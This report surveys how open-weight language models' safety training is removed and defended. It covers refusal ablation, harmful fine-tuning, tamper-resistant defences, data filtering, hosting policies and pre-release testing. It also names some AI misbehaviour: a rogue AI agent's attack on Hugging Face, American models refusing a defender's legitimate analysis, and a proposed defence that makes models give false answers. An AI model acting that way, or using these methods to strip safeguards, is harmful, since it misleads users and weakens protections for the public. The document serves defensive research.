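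Money limits how large a safety team a company can support. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was $105 million, which is small for a company that trains models near the frontier, but its market value had reached $65 billion by July 2026, so it could probably raise more. Publishing basic results also costs little, since CAISI's test of malicious cyber requests used 30 prompts. Wealth doesn't guarantee good practice either, as Meta is far richer than Z.ai and got a lower grade for current harms.

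Time may matter more, because a laboratory that sells itself on catching up has a reason to skip tests that delay a release. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 matched the overall ability of an American model released about six months earlier, and put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, four days after the two institutes reported that the model's safeguards allowed cyberattacks. The same report found Kimi K3 well behind the leaders, which may have reassured the company. Moonshot later removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it was willing to give up some ability for safety.

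A lack of skill or money therefore better explains why these laboratories protect their models weakly against persistent attackers than why they say nothing about testing. Most of them seem to want some safety training but to give it lower priority than capability and speed.

### Organisations that want fewer refusals

Security firms have the clearest professional reason to pay for fewer refusals, and companies such as WhiteRabbitNeo and Abliteration already cater to them.

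The government testing body CAISI tested the abilities of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models using versions that had no outer safeguards but kept their safety training. This arrangement lets a trusted organisation, but not the general public, do work that the safeguards would block. Because it is only for testing, it doesn't show that government departments want unrestricted models for daily use.

Armed forces also have reason to want fewer refusals, since their ordinary work involves weapons and attacks. But they need a model that obeys their own rules and resists manipulation by an enemy, so a model with no restraints would suit them poorly, even if they objected to most refusals meant for civilian users.

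### Who keeps, replaces or rejects inherited alignment

Businesses that serve the public have the most reason to keep the alignment a model comes with, especially its honesty and resistance to hijacking. Many others keep it by default because it rarely affects their work. Neither group has much reason to keep every refusal, and a company with a specialised product may want to loosen some and add others.

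Trailing laboratories mostly want to set their own rules. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models, and Chinese law gives developers little choice about some political content. Perplexity replaced DeepSeek's political rules when it made R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1. Security firms and armed forces also want their own rules, which would permit their work but still require models to follow instructions and protect secrets.

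Very few legitimate organisations seem to want no alignment at all. Companies that sell uncensored models come closest, but even Abliteration refuses to provide some material, and its customers still need a model that does what they ask. Criminal groups have less reason to want limits that protect other people, but they would also want a model that is honest with them.

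## Can safeguards be built that survive tampering?

No published safeguard reliably keeps a model refusing harmful requests once a determined person starts changing its weights. Several make tampering harder, but usually only one kind of tampering, and they sometimes severely weaken the model's ordinary abilities. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data has worked better, at least in biology, though a model can still look up the missing information.

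Casper and colleagues note that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a tamper-resistant one can only make removal take more effort than it is worth. Resistance alone is easy to achieve, because a developer could overwrite a model's weights with random numbers, but that would make the model useless. The challenge is to make a model hard to adapt for harmful use while keeping it useful to ordinary users.

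### Training against simulated tampering

The best-known attempt is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The developer starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, then simulates an attack by fine-tuning a temporary copy on harmful material for 64 weight updates. The developer measures how unsafe the copy has become and adjusts the original so that the same attack would do less damage. The researchers repeated this cycle 100 times to protect refusals and 750 times to suppress dangerous knowledge.

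In mathematical terms, TAR searches for the weights θ that make this total as small as possible:

λ₁ × average of L_attack(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_ability(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack, and L_attack is a penalty that grows with the attack's success. L_ability is a penalty for losing ordinary abilities, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each penalty counts. For biology, the researchers set λ₁ to 4 and λ₂ to 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the penalties are 0.5 for the attack and 0.3 for lost ability. The total is then 4 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 2.3. A change that lowered the first penalty to 0.4 but raised the second to 0.6 would reduce the total to 2.2, so training would push the model towards it. TAR can therefore make a model more resistant to attack at the expense of some ordinary ability.

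The model's resistance to tampering depended heavily on the choice of attack penalty. When the penalty rewarded the model for maximizing the attacker's training error, the model disrupted only the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker soon recovered. With a penalty that rewarded staying uncertain about the next word, the model eventually resisted the whole simulated attack.

TAR did well at suppressing weapons-related knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The undefended model correctly answered 70.5 percent of the biology questions in WMDP, a test of such knowledge, while the TAR version answered 28.1 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. The TAR version's score averaged only 35.2 percent across 26 fine-tuning attacks, while versions with other defences recovered to more than 60 percent. But TAR also reduced accuracy on unrelated subjects, by an average of 10.6 percentage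 points across the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity versions.

TAR did much less to protect refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model gave harmful answers to 63.9 percent of test requests on average, compared with 72.5 percent for the ordinary model. The TAR model's conversation score also dropped from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. The refusal result is the more relevant one for people who make uncensored models, because they are trying to remove refusals.

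### Making harmful training damage the whole model

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) presents SEAM, a method that lets an attacker's training go ahead but makes it ruin the model.

Fine-tuning repeatedly moves the weights in whatever direction most reduces the model's errors on the training examples. In an ordinary model, this can improve harmful answers without hurting much else, so uncensored models stay useful. SEAM changes the model so that the direction that improves harmful answers is as nearly opposite as possible to the one that improves ordinary answers. An attacker who trains the model to give better harmful answers then makes its ordinary answers worse. SEAM also makes harmful answers less likely to begin with, so the attacker needs more training steps and does more damage to the model along the way.

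The researchers tested SEAM on Llama-2-7B by fine-tuning the model on kinds of harmful material left out of SEAM's training. Ability in this table is the average score on four general tests.

| Stage | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 5.0% | 51.6% | 3.8% | 50.9% |
| Weakest attack | 27.1% | 51.9% | 11.7% | 49.7% |
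| Strongest attack | 77.5% | 48.9% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

After the strongest attack, the SEAM version scored close to chance on some tests. Its harmfulness score was zero because it could no longer write anything informative, not because it had gone back to refusing.

Ordinary users lost little performance in these tests. After fine-tuning for legitimate tasks, the SEAM version scored 1.5 points lower than the undefended model on mathematics and 3.3 points higher on following instructions. When one in five training examples was harmful, the SEAM version kept its abilities and had a harmfulness score of 9.5 percent, compared with 76.6 percent for the undefended model. A business with some harmful examples in its data would therefore be unlikely to destroy its model by accident.

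Self-destruction is a limited deterrent, though, because an attacker who ruins one copy of the model can start again from the original file. SEAM offers lasting protection only if every attempt the attacker can afford fails. Wang and colleagues tried several attacks designed to get around it, but they acknowledge that someone might find a way to train the model for a specific harmful task while preserving its abilities. They also did not test very large models.

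### Protecting refusals from ablation

TAR and SEAM defend against fine-tuning. Refusal ablation involves no fine-tuning, so it needs separate defences. Most of these try to make the refusal direction harder to find or less important.

The simplest safeguard is to spread refusal through the whole reply, because ordinary refusals depend mostly on their first few words. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three small models on full replies that explained the reasons for refusing. Ablation then lowered refusal rates by at most 10 percent, compared with 70 to 80 percent for the ordinary versions. The researchers report that general performance stayed about the same.

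Another approach adds a decoy for the attacker to remove. Ablation finds the refusal direction by comparing a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) rewired a few little-used processing units to produce a large extra signal whenever a request looks harmful. This signal dominates the comparison but is at right angles to the real refusal direction, so an attacker mostly removes the decoy and the model keeps refusing.

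Decoys take about two minutes to add on a single GPU. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they reduced the success rate of standard ablation from 85 to 1.8 percent, and the model still answered harmless requests. They also cut the success rate of the automated tool Heretic from 88.7 to 18 percent. But an attacker who searched again after each removal succeeded up to 65 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent against the best of the slower, trained defences.

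Muhamed and colleagues also assume that the attacker does no fine-tuning and cannot get a copy of the model without the decoys. The first assumption is generous, since fine-tuning a small model costs a few dollars. The second means the method cannot protect models that are already public. A hosting site could add decoys to its copy of Llama, but anyone could use one of the many unprotected copies.

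Hiding the refusal signal can also raise refusals without reducing harm. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, replaced the signal with random substitutes and adjusted later parts of the model to compensate. After ablation, the refusal score of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model was 14.7 points higher than without the defence, but its rate of harmful output was about the same. The defence also made this model somewhat less useful. Llama-3-8B lost less than half a point on a knowledge test, but its refusals rose by only about two points.

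The newest of these defences makes harmful and harmless requests look more alike along the direction that ablation removes. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, measure how far apart the two groups are:

separability = (difference between the averages)² ÷ (sum of the variances)

The variance measures how widely the requests in a group scatter around their average. If the averages are 10 apart and each group has a variance of 4, separability is 100 ÷ 8 = 12.5. If training brings the averages to 2 apart, separability falls to 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5, which leaves an attacker a much smaller difference to find. The same training penalises any change in what the model refuses or how it answers harmless requests, so its refusals must come to depend on something other than that direction.

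In the researchers' own comparison, INSEP had the best average score of seven defences across five attacks and eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Many earlier studies count only harmful answers, so a defence that makes a model produce gibberish looks safe. Brugere and colleagues also scored whether replies were coherent and direct, and whether the model refused harmless requests. They did not test INSEP against fine-tuning.

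A developer can also simulate ablation during training, much as TAR simulates fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, call this abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). On a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model, ART reduced ablation's success rate from 93 to 49 percent, but it also raised the model's refusal rate on a set of harmless requests from 0 to 11 percent. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it reduced ablation's success rate from 99 to 65 percent and did nothing against fine-tuning. Of the defenses compared, ART combined with TAR gave the best result against both attacks together, but fine-tuning still succeeded on 43 percent of requests, down from about 77 percent, and ablation on 67 percent.

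Some researchers would have the model give false answers instead of trying to preserve its refusals. Young describes a defence of this kind that makes most answers to hazardous requests false once someone removes the refusals. Casper and colleagues discuss a related idea, teaching a model incorrect beliefs about dangerous procedures, but current methods often fail to generalise and can disturb related knowledge. Even if these problems were solved, the model would still be deceiving its users. A toxicologist may act on a confident false answer, but would know to look elsewhere after a refusal.

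### What happens when outsiders test the defences

Most of the encouraging results come from the people who designed the defences, and the defences usually do much worse when others test them.

Kuo and colleagues applied ablation to versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct protected by SEAM or TAR. This table shows the percentage of harmful requests that worked before and after ablation on three standard test sets, and each version's knowledge score before ablation.

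| Version | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench | Knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13 → 85 | 5 → 97 | 7 → 97 | 68.0 |
| SEAM | 2 → 73 | 0 → 96 | 1 → 93 | 63.0 |
| TAR | 5 → 26 | 4 → 62 | 29 → 33 | 47.4 |

SEAM gave almost no protection on two of the three sets. This is expected, because its trap works only when someone trains the model on harmful material, and ablation involves no such training. SEAM also lowered the model's knowledge score by five points here, compared with less than one in the original study, though the two studies used different models and training data.

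These rates overstate how often a single edited model would give a harmful answer. Kuo and colleagues tried up to 96 variations of the edit and counted a request as successful if any of them produced a harmful answer. When they chose one variation in advance, the rate on BeaverTails was 58 percent for SEAM and 6 percent for TAR.

TAR looks much stronger than SEAM, but the tested version had lost 20 points of knowledge, and a less capable model may fail to give harmful answers simply because its answers are worse in general. TAR's resistance also varied widely. Ablation succeeded on 26 percent of requests in this experiment, but on 83 percent in another by the same researchers, with the same model family and test set. A developer could not safely rely on a defence that varies this much.

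In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test, applying nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences. For each model and attack, they searched for the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a knowledge test by no more than a tenth. They then rated its answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for willingness, detail and persuasiveness.

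For every model, at least one attack pushed the score above 0.74. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12 compared with the undefended Llama model, but even before the attacks its accuracy on the knowledge test was only 18 percent, compared with 45 percent for the original. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format. In smaller experiments, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as vulnerable as the small ones.

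Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences and applied them to three models. Four barely changed the average harmfulness score after deliberate attacks. Two others reduced the Llama models' knowledge scores to below 10 percent, and the damaged models still gave harmful answers after tampering. The seventh, TAR, helped slightly on one model and not at all on the other two.

Some defences did better against a much weaker attack, which used at most 64 training steps and data that was only 2 percent harmful. After careful adjustment, a defence called Booster reduced one Qwen model's harmfulness score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence would be little use against someone who wants an uncensored model, but it could help a company that fine-tunes on customer messages without noticing that a few are harmful. Developers might reasonably adopt it to guard against such accidents,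 as long as they don't present it as protection against deliberate removal.

Casper and colleagues found a similar gap between claims and outside tests across the field. Developers of defences often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but in outside tests the best defences have held for only several hundred training steps. The gap is probably real but smaller than it looks, because each step normally uses several examples. The standard attack on SEAM, for instance, used 1,000 examples in 250 steps, and at that rate several hundred steps could mean a few thousand examples.

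Developers of the most capable open-weight models rarely publish such tests. As far as Casper and colleagues could tell, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it before release by deliberately fine-tuning it for harm.

### Are newer models harder to strip?

Even if laboratory defences fail, ordinary improvements in safety training might make each new generation of models harder to tamper with. Young tested this by trying to remove refusals from older and newer releases, then counting how many of 972 harmful requests the edited models still refused.

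Whether newer models resisted tampering better than older ones depended on the model family and the method. With methods that remove a refusal direction, the newer OLMo model, from the Allen Institute for AI, still refused 37 percentage points more of the requests than its predecessor, while the newer Mistral model refused about one point less. With a newer method that does not rely on finding a direction, the newer of two large Qwen models still refused 34 points more than the older one, while the newer Gemma model refused 26 points less.

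Some of these differences may be due to chance. Young made most of the edits only once, and repeated edits of the smaller models typically differed by about nine points. The newer Qwen model's refusal rate was also 13 points higher than its predecessor's before editing, so part of its apparent resistance comes from a stricter starting point. The results also depended on which requests were used. With direction-based methods, the newer Gemma model looked more resistant on requests for malicious code but less resistant on the standard public test sets.

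The increase for OLMo is the best supported, but a publicly available uncensored version of the same new model refused only 0.7 percent of the requests, so somebody had already found a way past whatever made it resistant to Young's edits. That resistance also may not have come from better safety training, since a change in a model's internal design can accidentally make an edit less effective.

### Leaving the knowledge out

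All these defences share a weakness because they leave the dangerous knowledge in the model. Filtering the training data keeps that knowledge out from the start.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) is the most important test of this idea. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, and for some of them filtered material relevant to biological threats out of the training data. A first check that used little compute picked out suspicious documents for a more careful check. The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning.

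The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. That was more than ten times as much as models with earlier defences could withstand, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training the models on the filtered data. Kyle O'Brien and Stephen Casper worked on both papers, so this favourable account is not independent.

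The filter also discarded many harmless documents. That may be acceptable in a research model, but a company selling a model to biologists would care more about losing them. A developer may not discover that a filter failed until after a long training run, and might then have to start again. Filters that work on English text may also miss the same material in other languages.

It is also unclear how well the result carries over to larger models, which may learn more from whatever a filter misses. The early evidence is mixed. Casper and colleagues cite Wallace and colleagues, who found OpenAI's filtering for gpt-oss ineffective. The two projects may have differed in how much data they removed and how carefully, but developers usually publish too little about their filters for anyone to tell.

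The 10,000 steps are also a smaller barrier than they sound. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars on a small model. The attacker's main difficulty may be finding good training material, which could stop an amateur but probably not an expert.

### What a model can look up or learn later

The most serious limit of filtering is that a model can use information it wasn't trained on. A filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when O'Brien and colleagues gave it a text containing the answer, such as a passage from a textbook or scientific paper. Many people now connect models to search tools, so a filtered model could find such texts itself.

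A company that runs a closed model can block dangerous searches, but anyone running an open-weight model can switch such checks off. O'Brien and colleagues found that one earlier method for suppressing dangerous output stopped models from using material supplied to them, but tampering could undo it. Casper and colleagues know of no tamper-resistant way to stop a model from using such material.

Filtering may still help when a model can search. Human experts are better than beginners at finding and judging technical information, so an attacker's model with little expertise in a field may choose poor sources or miss errors that a more expert model would catch. Casper and colleagues find this plausible but say that nobody had tested it directly in large models.

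Other researchers are trying to make it harder to teach a model knowledge it lacks. In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) began by showing why existing "unlearning" methods, which train a model to suppress particular knowledge, are not enough. They applied four of these methods to a model, using a few facts about 20 authors, then fine-tuned it on different facts about the same authors. The most effective method lowered the model's recall score to 0.032, but the fine-tuning raised it to 0.257. The model had stopped producing the facts without becoming much worse at learning them.

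In the experiments, the internal units most active in learning the first set of facts were often the ones that changed most when the model learned the second. Blocking changes to the top 10 percent of these units reduced what the model learned by 24 percent. The proposed defence, gradient sealing, alters such units so that further training hardly affects them. It resisted new learning better than earlier unlearning methods, but those fail easily. Someone who controls the weights could also look for other units to train, so the method needs the kind of outside testing that exposed the weaknesses of TAR and SEAM.

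### Why filtering works better for subjects than for skills

Detailed knowledge of a dangerous pathogen appears in a limited set of documents, and most chatbot users never need it, so a developer can leave those documents out of the training data without doing much damage to the model's other abilities. Restoring the knowledge means teaching the model many facts, which takes far more than the ten or a hundred examples that can undo refusal training.

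Filtering can also fail when the subject removed is too narrow. Casper and colleagues report that filtering has created durable gaps in models' knowledge when developers removed whole areas of science or engineering, but not when they removed only a niche topic. This is likely because a model can learn or work out much of a niche topic from neighbouring material. A developer therefore has to remove enough of the surrounding field to prevent this without making the model useless to legitimate scientists.

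Filtering pretraining data gives little lasting protection against simple tendencies, such as being rude or complying with harmful requests, because a model can learn them later from very few examples.

Hacking is a harder case because it relies so much on general skills. Attackers and ordinary programmers both have to read code, understand networks, spot mistakes and keep trying when something fails. Finding a flaw in order to fix it is also much of the work of exploiting it. A developer can delete attack manuals from the training data, but removing everything that teaches these skills would mean giving up on a useful coding model.

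Suppose a developer's old model scores 30 percent on a hacking test, and its new model would score 90 percent. The developer removes cyberattack material from the new model's training data, and the score falls to 80 percent. Filtering has cut the new model's score by a ninth, but it is still far better at hacking than the old one.

Much of the remaining ability would probably come from general programming skill, but some might come from attack material the filter missed, and a single test score couldn't separate the two. The score also wouldn't show how much of the lost ability someone could restore by fine-tuning the published weights. The filtering might make the model less useful to people who test their own systems for weaknesses.

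Many other harms need even less specialised knowledge. A model can write a fraudulent email or a campaign of abuse with the same skills it uses for a business letter. No developer could filter out those skills and still produce a useful chatbot, so refusals remain the main safeguard in the weights against such uses.

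## Would lasting safeguards or limits on distribution change what people can get?

A lasting safeguard on one model would do little to stop a determined person if somebody else publishes a similar model without one. It would help more if the protected model were much more capable than its rivals, or if every leading open-weight developer adopted the same protection. Hosting sites can make models stripped of safety training harder to find but can't take back copies people have already downloaded, and the law barely addresses the people who make these models.

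### The substitution argument

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer publishes Model A in January with a safeguard nobody can remove. Model A scores 80 out of 100 on a test of hacking ability, while the best unprotected model scores 50. In May another developer publishes Model B, which scores 78 and has ordinary safety training that anyone can strip. People who want help with hacking will use the best model that provides it, so what they can get is:

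available ability = highest score among models that will help or that someone can strip

| | January to April | From May |
|---|---|---|
| Model A has the lasting safeguard | 50 | 78 |
| Model A has ordinary safety training | 80 | 80 |
| Ability the safeguard withholds | 30 | 2 |

The safeguard on Model A never fails, but after four months it makes almost no difference. The two points it still withholds could matter if some attack needed a score of 79. The 30 points it withheld earlier wouldn't hinder a fraudster who only needs a score of 40.

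In October 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing cyberattack material from its training data. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the released model solved 81 percent of the tasks in Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, while a version trained with that material solved 90.5 percent. But DeepSeek's open model, V4.1 Flash, scored 85.7 percent on the same test, so a user could recover about half of the lost ability by switching models.

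Safeguards on closed models also do little to stop people who can switch to a less protected model. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic sells Claude, so it has an interest in that comparison, but an attacker whom Claude refuses can still use GLM-5.3.

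### When protection still helps

A safeguard is more valuable when closed models have a large lead over open-weight ones, because defenders have more time to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind closed ones on hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. Anthropic used its lead to give trusted defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, its first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3, which can also build such exploits, came out a few months later.

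Leads among open-weight models can be much shorter. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 was the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks, but in July NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, reported that Kimi K3 had overtaken it. Even a perfect safeguard on GLM-5.2 would therefore have given defenders less than two months.

Small inconveniences can also deter casual users, but this is a better argument for safety training in general than for making it permanent. Ordinary safety training already stops someone who gives up after one refusal. A tamper-resistant safeguard would also stop people who would download an uncensored copy of the protected model but wouldn't bother to download a different uncensored model. There are probably few of them, since both take about the same effort.

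Tamper resistance could still affect casual users indirectly, since they mostly rely on copies from which more skilled people have removed the safety training. If a safeguard made removal difficult enough, casual users would have fewer of these copies to download.

If all the leading open-weight developers protected their models, they would avoid the substitution problem, but a single exception would bring it back. If five developers each had a 90 percent chance of releasing a model whose protection held, and the chances were independent, all five would succeed only 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵ = 0.59). A developer that stayed out could also attract users annoyed with the others. Models already in circulation would remain available, so even perfect cooperation would keep the capabilities people can get from growing but wouldn't reduce them.

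### What happened with Stable Diffusion 2.0

The best-known case of users rejecting a safeguard built into a model is Stable Diffusion 2.0, an open-weight image generator that the British company Stability AI released in November 2022. Stability AI had used an automatic classifier to remove sexual images from the training data. The company's founder, Emad Mostaque, told users that an open model shouldn't be able to produce both images of children and sexual content, because people could combine the two.

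The classifier gave each image a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it was to be unsafe, and version 2.0 was trained only on images that scored below 0.1. This cutoff removed many harmless pictures of people. Users complained that the new model was bad at human bodies and that it no longer produced nudity or imitated particular artists.

Stability AI released version 2.1 about two weeks later. It acknowledged that the filter had been too aggressive and finished training the new version on images that scored below 0.98, which excluded only those the classifier rated as almost certain to be adult content. The reversal was partial, since the company still described adult content as filtered out.

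Many hobbyists never moved to either version. They kept using and adapting version 1.5, which was only weeks older than 2.0 and had no comparable filter. They already had this substitute on their computers, whereas people usually have to wait for a rival to catch up.

The episode is weaker evidence that users reject narrow safeguards. Stability AI had also replaced the component that interprets written prompts, which probably explains much of the trouble with artists' styles. Since the filter made ordinary pictures of people worse, many users had reason to complain even if they didn't want sexual images. A filter that removed only sexual content would have been a fairer test, though the popularity of sexual role-play suggests that users would have objected to it too.

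### Would people resist safeguards limited to weapons or cyberattack?

Safeguards limited to biological weapons would probably meet little resistance, since most users other than biologists would never notice that the knowledge was missing.

Kimi K3.1 Pro gives an early indication of how people respond to a cyber filter. In a December 2026 article, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka reported that the model led open-weight models on an independent index of overall ability, so the filter evidently hadn't made it uncompetitive. But the filter was quite mild, since the original Kimi K3 had scored only 33.3 percent on Moonshot's hacking test.

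Stricter limits on help with cyberattacks would face more opposition from defenders. In July 2026, Hugging Face needed to analyse data from a rogue AI agent's attack on its systems. Leading American models declined because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, according to a Reuters report cited in *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026). Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead, as SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) also reports.

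GLM-5.2 was an ordinary release, so the incident is a better argument against refusing every request that involves an attack than it is for uncensored models. A closed provider could also have exempted a verified security team, which a publisher of open weights cannot do.

### What hosting sites remove

Hugging Face's rules could cover many uncensored models. Its content policy, as recorded in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, bans content that attempts to generate malicious code or is "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices". Uploaders must take steps to reduce the risk of a model producing child sexual abuse material or pro-terror material. Hugging Face can remove a model or close its owner's account, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*.

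Hugging Face seems to intervene rarely. Stokel-Walker reported in Transformer on 11 November 2026 that it had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many others remained available. According to a Taiwanese summary of that report, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), the removed model was a version of GLM-5.3 advertised for "offensive cyber operations", which Hugging Face took down in early October. Other models by the same maker remained, including a version of GLM-5.3 advertised as refusing only 7.5 percent of harmful requests.

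The policy's wording may partly explain this. A model marketed for attacks is plainly "designed" for them, but an abliterated general-purpose model will help with malware, erotica and tax returns alike. GitHub says it considers context when judging AI tools, including how a project is marketed. Such a standard spares legitimate research, but it also often lets makers keep a model online by rewriting its description.

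A site could instead test models' behavior and remove those that readily write malware. That would be harder to evade, but it would also catch some ordinary releases, which sometimes comply with such requests. Hugging Face would then have to explain why it deleted a hobbyist's model and kept a large company's equally compliant one.

Vague wording can't explain every case, though. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of models whose file names openly advertised pornographic images of female celebrities, in breach of the site's policy. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), Hugging Face called consent a core value and said it would step into disputes between users and model owners "only when necessary". A company that mostly waits for complaints will miss many violations on a site that large.

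Firmer enforcement on one site can move models to another. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced under pressure from payment processors that it would ban models of real people. Its users organised an archive, which was easier because Civitai had given uploaders some notice. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found the archived models on Hugging Face.

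Removal still deters some casual users, and it costs makers the download counts and publicity that come with a popular page.

### Licences and detection tools

A licence can forbid harmful uses, but it works only if the developer can find the person who broke it and is willing to go to court. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta's models, which Chinese researchers allegedly used for military purposes despite an explicit ban in the licence. Restrictions also tend to get lost because people who upload modified versions don't reliably carry over the original model's terms, as Tse and colleagues note.

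Licences are easier to enforce against companies, which can be identified and have assets. Kimi K3's licence places commercial obligations on businesses that sell access to the model and earn above a set amount, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. A developer could use similar terms to forbid companies from selling an uncensored version, but many choose not to. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people modify the model and sell the result.

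Other researchers are building tools to detect altered safety training. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, describes a scanner that gives a model 16 pairs of similar requests on each of three subjects. One pair asks how to build an explosive device and how to build a birdhouse. The scanner then measures how far apart the model's activations are for the harmful and harmless requests:

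separation = difference between the two averages ÷ typical spread within each group

The separation is usually above 3.5 in a model with intact safety training. For example, if the averages were 9 apart and the spread were 2, the separation would be 4.5 and the model would pass. The scan takes 10 to 40 seconds, far less time than reading hundreds of answers.

The scanner classified 10 of 14 models correctly. Its worst failure was on an uncensored fine-tune that complied with 97 percent of harmful requests, even though its separation of 5.45 was well within the normal range. That fits the finding that fine-tuning can leave a model's internal signal of harm almost unchanged while the model stops acting on it. Messenger also describes a second check, which compares a model with a trusted copy of the original. This check caught an abliterated Gemma model that the basic scan had missed, but it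 did not catch the fine-tune.

A tool like this would be most useful to a business that downloads a seemingly ordinary model and wants to know whether anyone has tampered with it. It would help a hosting site much less. Most makers of uncensored models say in the model's title that they have removed the safety training, so the site's difficulty is deciding what to do about those models.

### Testing before release

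The decision to publish weights is a developer's last chance to limit what people can do with the model. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to estimate the worst-case risk by fine-tuning the model to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, as a well-funded attacker might. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe the method in a 2025 paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

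For biology, the researchers collected tasks related to creating biological threats and rewarded gpt-oss for doing them well while it browsed the web. For hacking, they trained it on "capture the flag" exercises, which involve breaking into a practice system to find hidden text. The resulting models still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its high-risk threshold in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

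This is a much better test than asking the finished model dangerous questions and counting its refusals. But it shows only what one team achieved with the methods of the time, and later attackers may have better training data or tools.

Basing a release decision on a comparison with other open-weight models also relies on the substitution argument, which holds that publishing one more model adds little risk if similar ability is already available. That is reasonable for a single release, but small increases can add up. If five developers each publish a model 4 points more capable than the last, each can truthfully say that it added only 4 points, though together they have raised the available ability by 20. Tse and colleagues warn about this kind of accumulation and recommend that developers periodically review the overall trend.

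They also want developers to test whether safeguards survive changes users might make, including fine-tuning, direct edits to the weights and merging with other models. Outside auditors would need full access to the weights to do this properly. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) likewise call for pre-release tests in which researchers deliberately retrain a model to be harmful.

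For now, competent testers can nearly always remove the safeguards, so tests are more useful when they measure how much dangerous ability this exposes. A developer can then filter the training data, delay releasing the weights or keep the model closed.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Z.ai announced it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Vetted security partners tested the model first, and the public could use it through Z.ai's service before the weights came out. The head start may have helped defenders. But the safeguards were still easy to bypass when Fasano and colleagues tested them, and the start-up Abliteration was offering an uncensored version by the end of the month.

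### What the law says in December 2026

The EU AI Act places most of its duties for general-purpose models on their developers. Developers who publish weights under a free and open licence are exempt from some documentation requirements, unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft, whether or not the weights are open.

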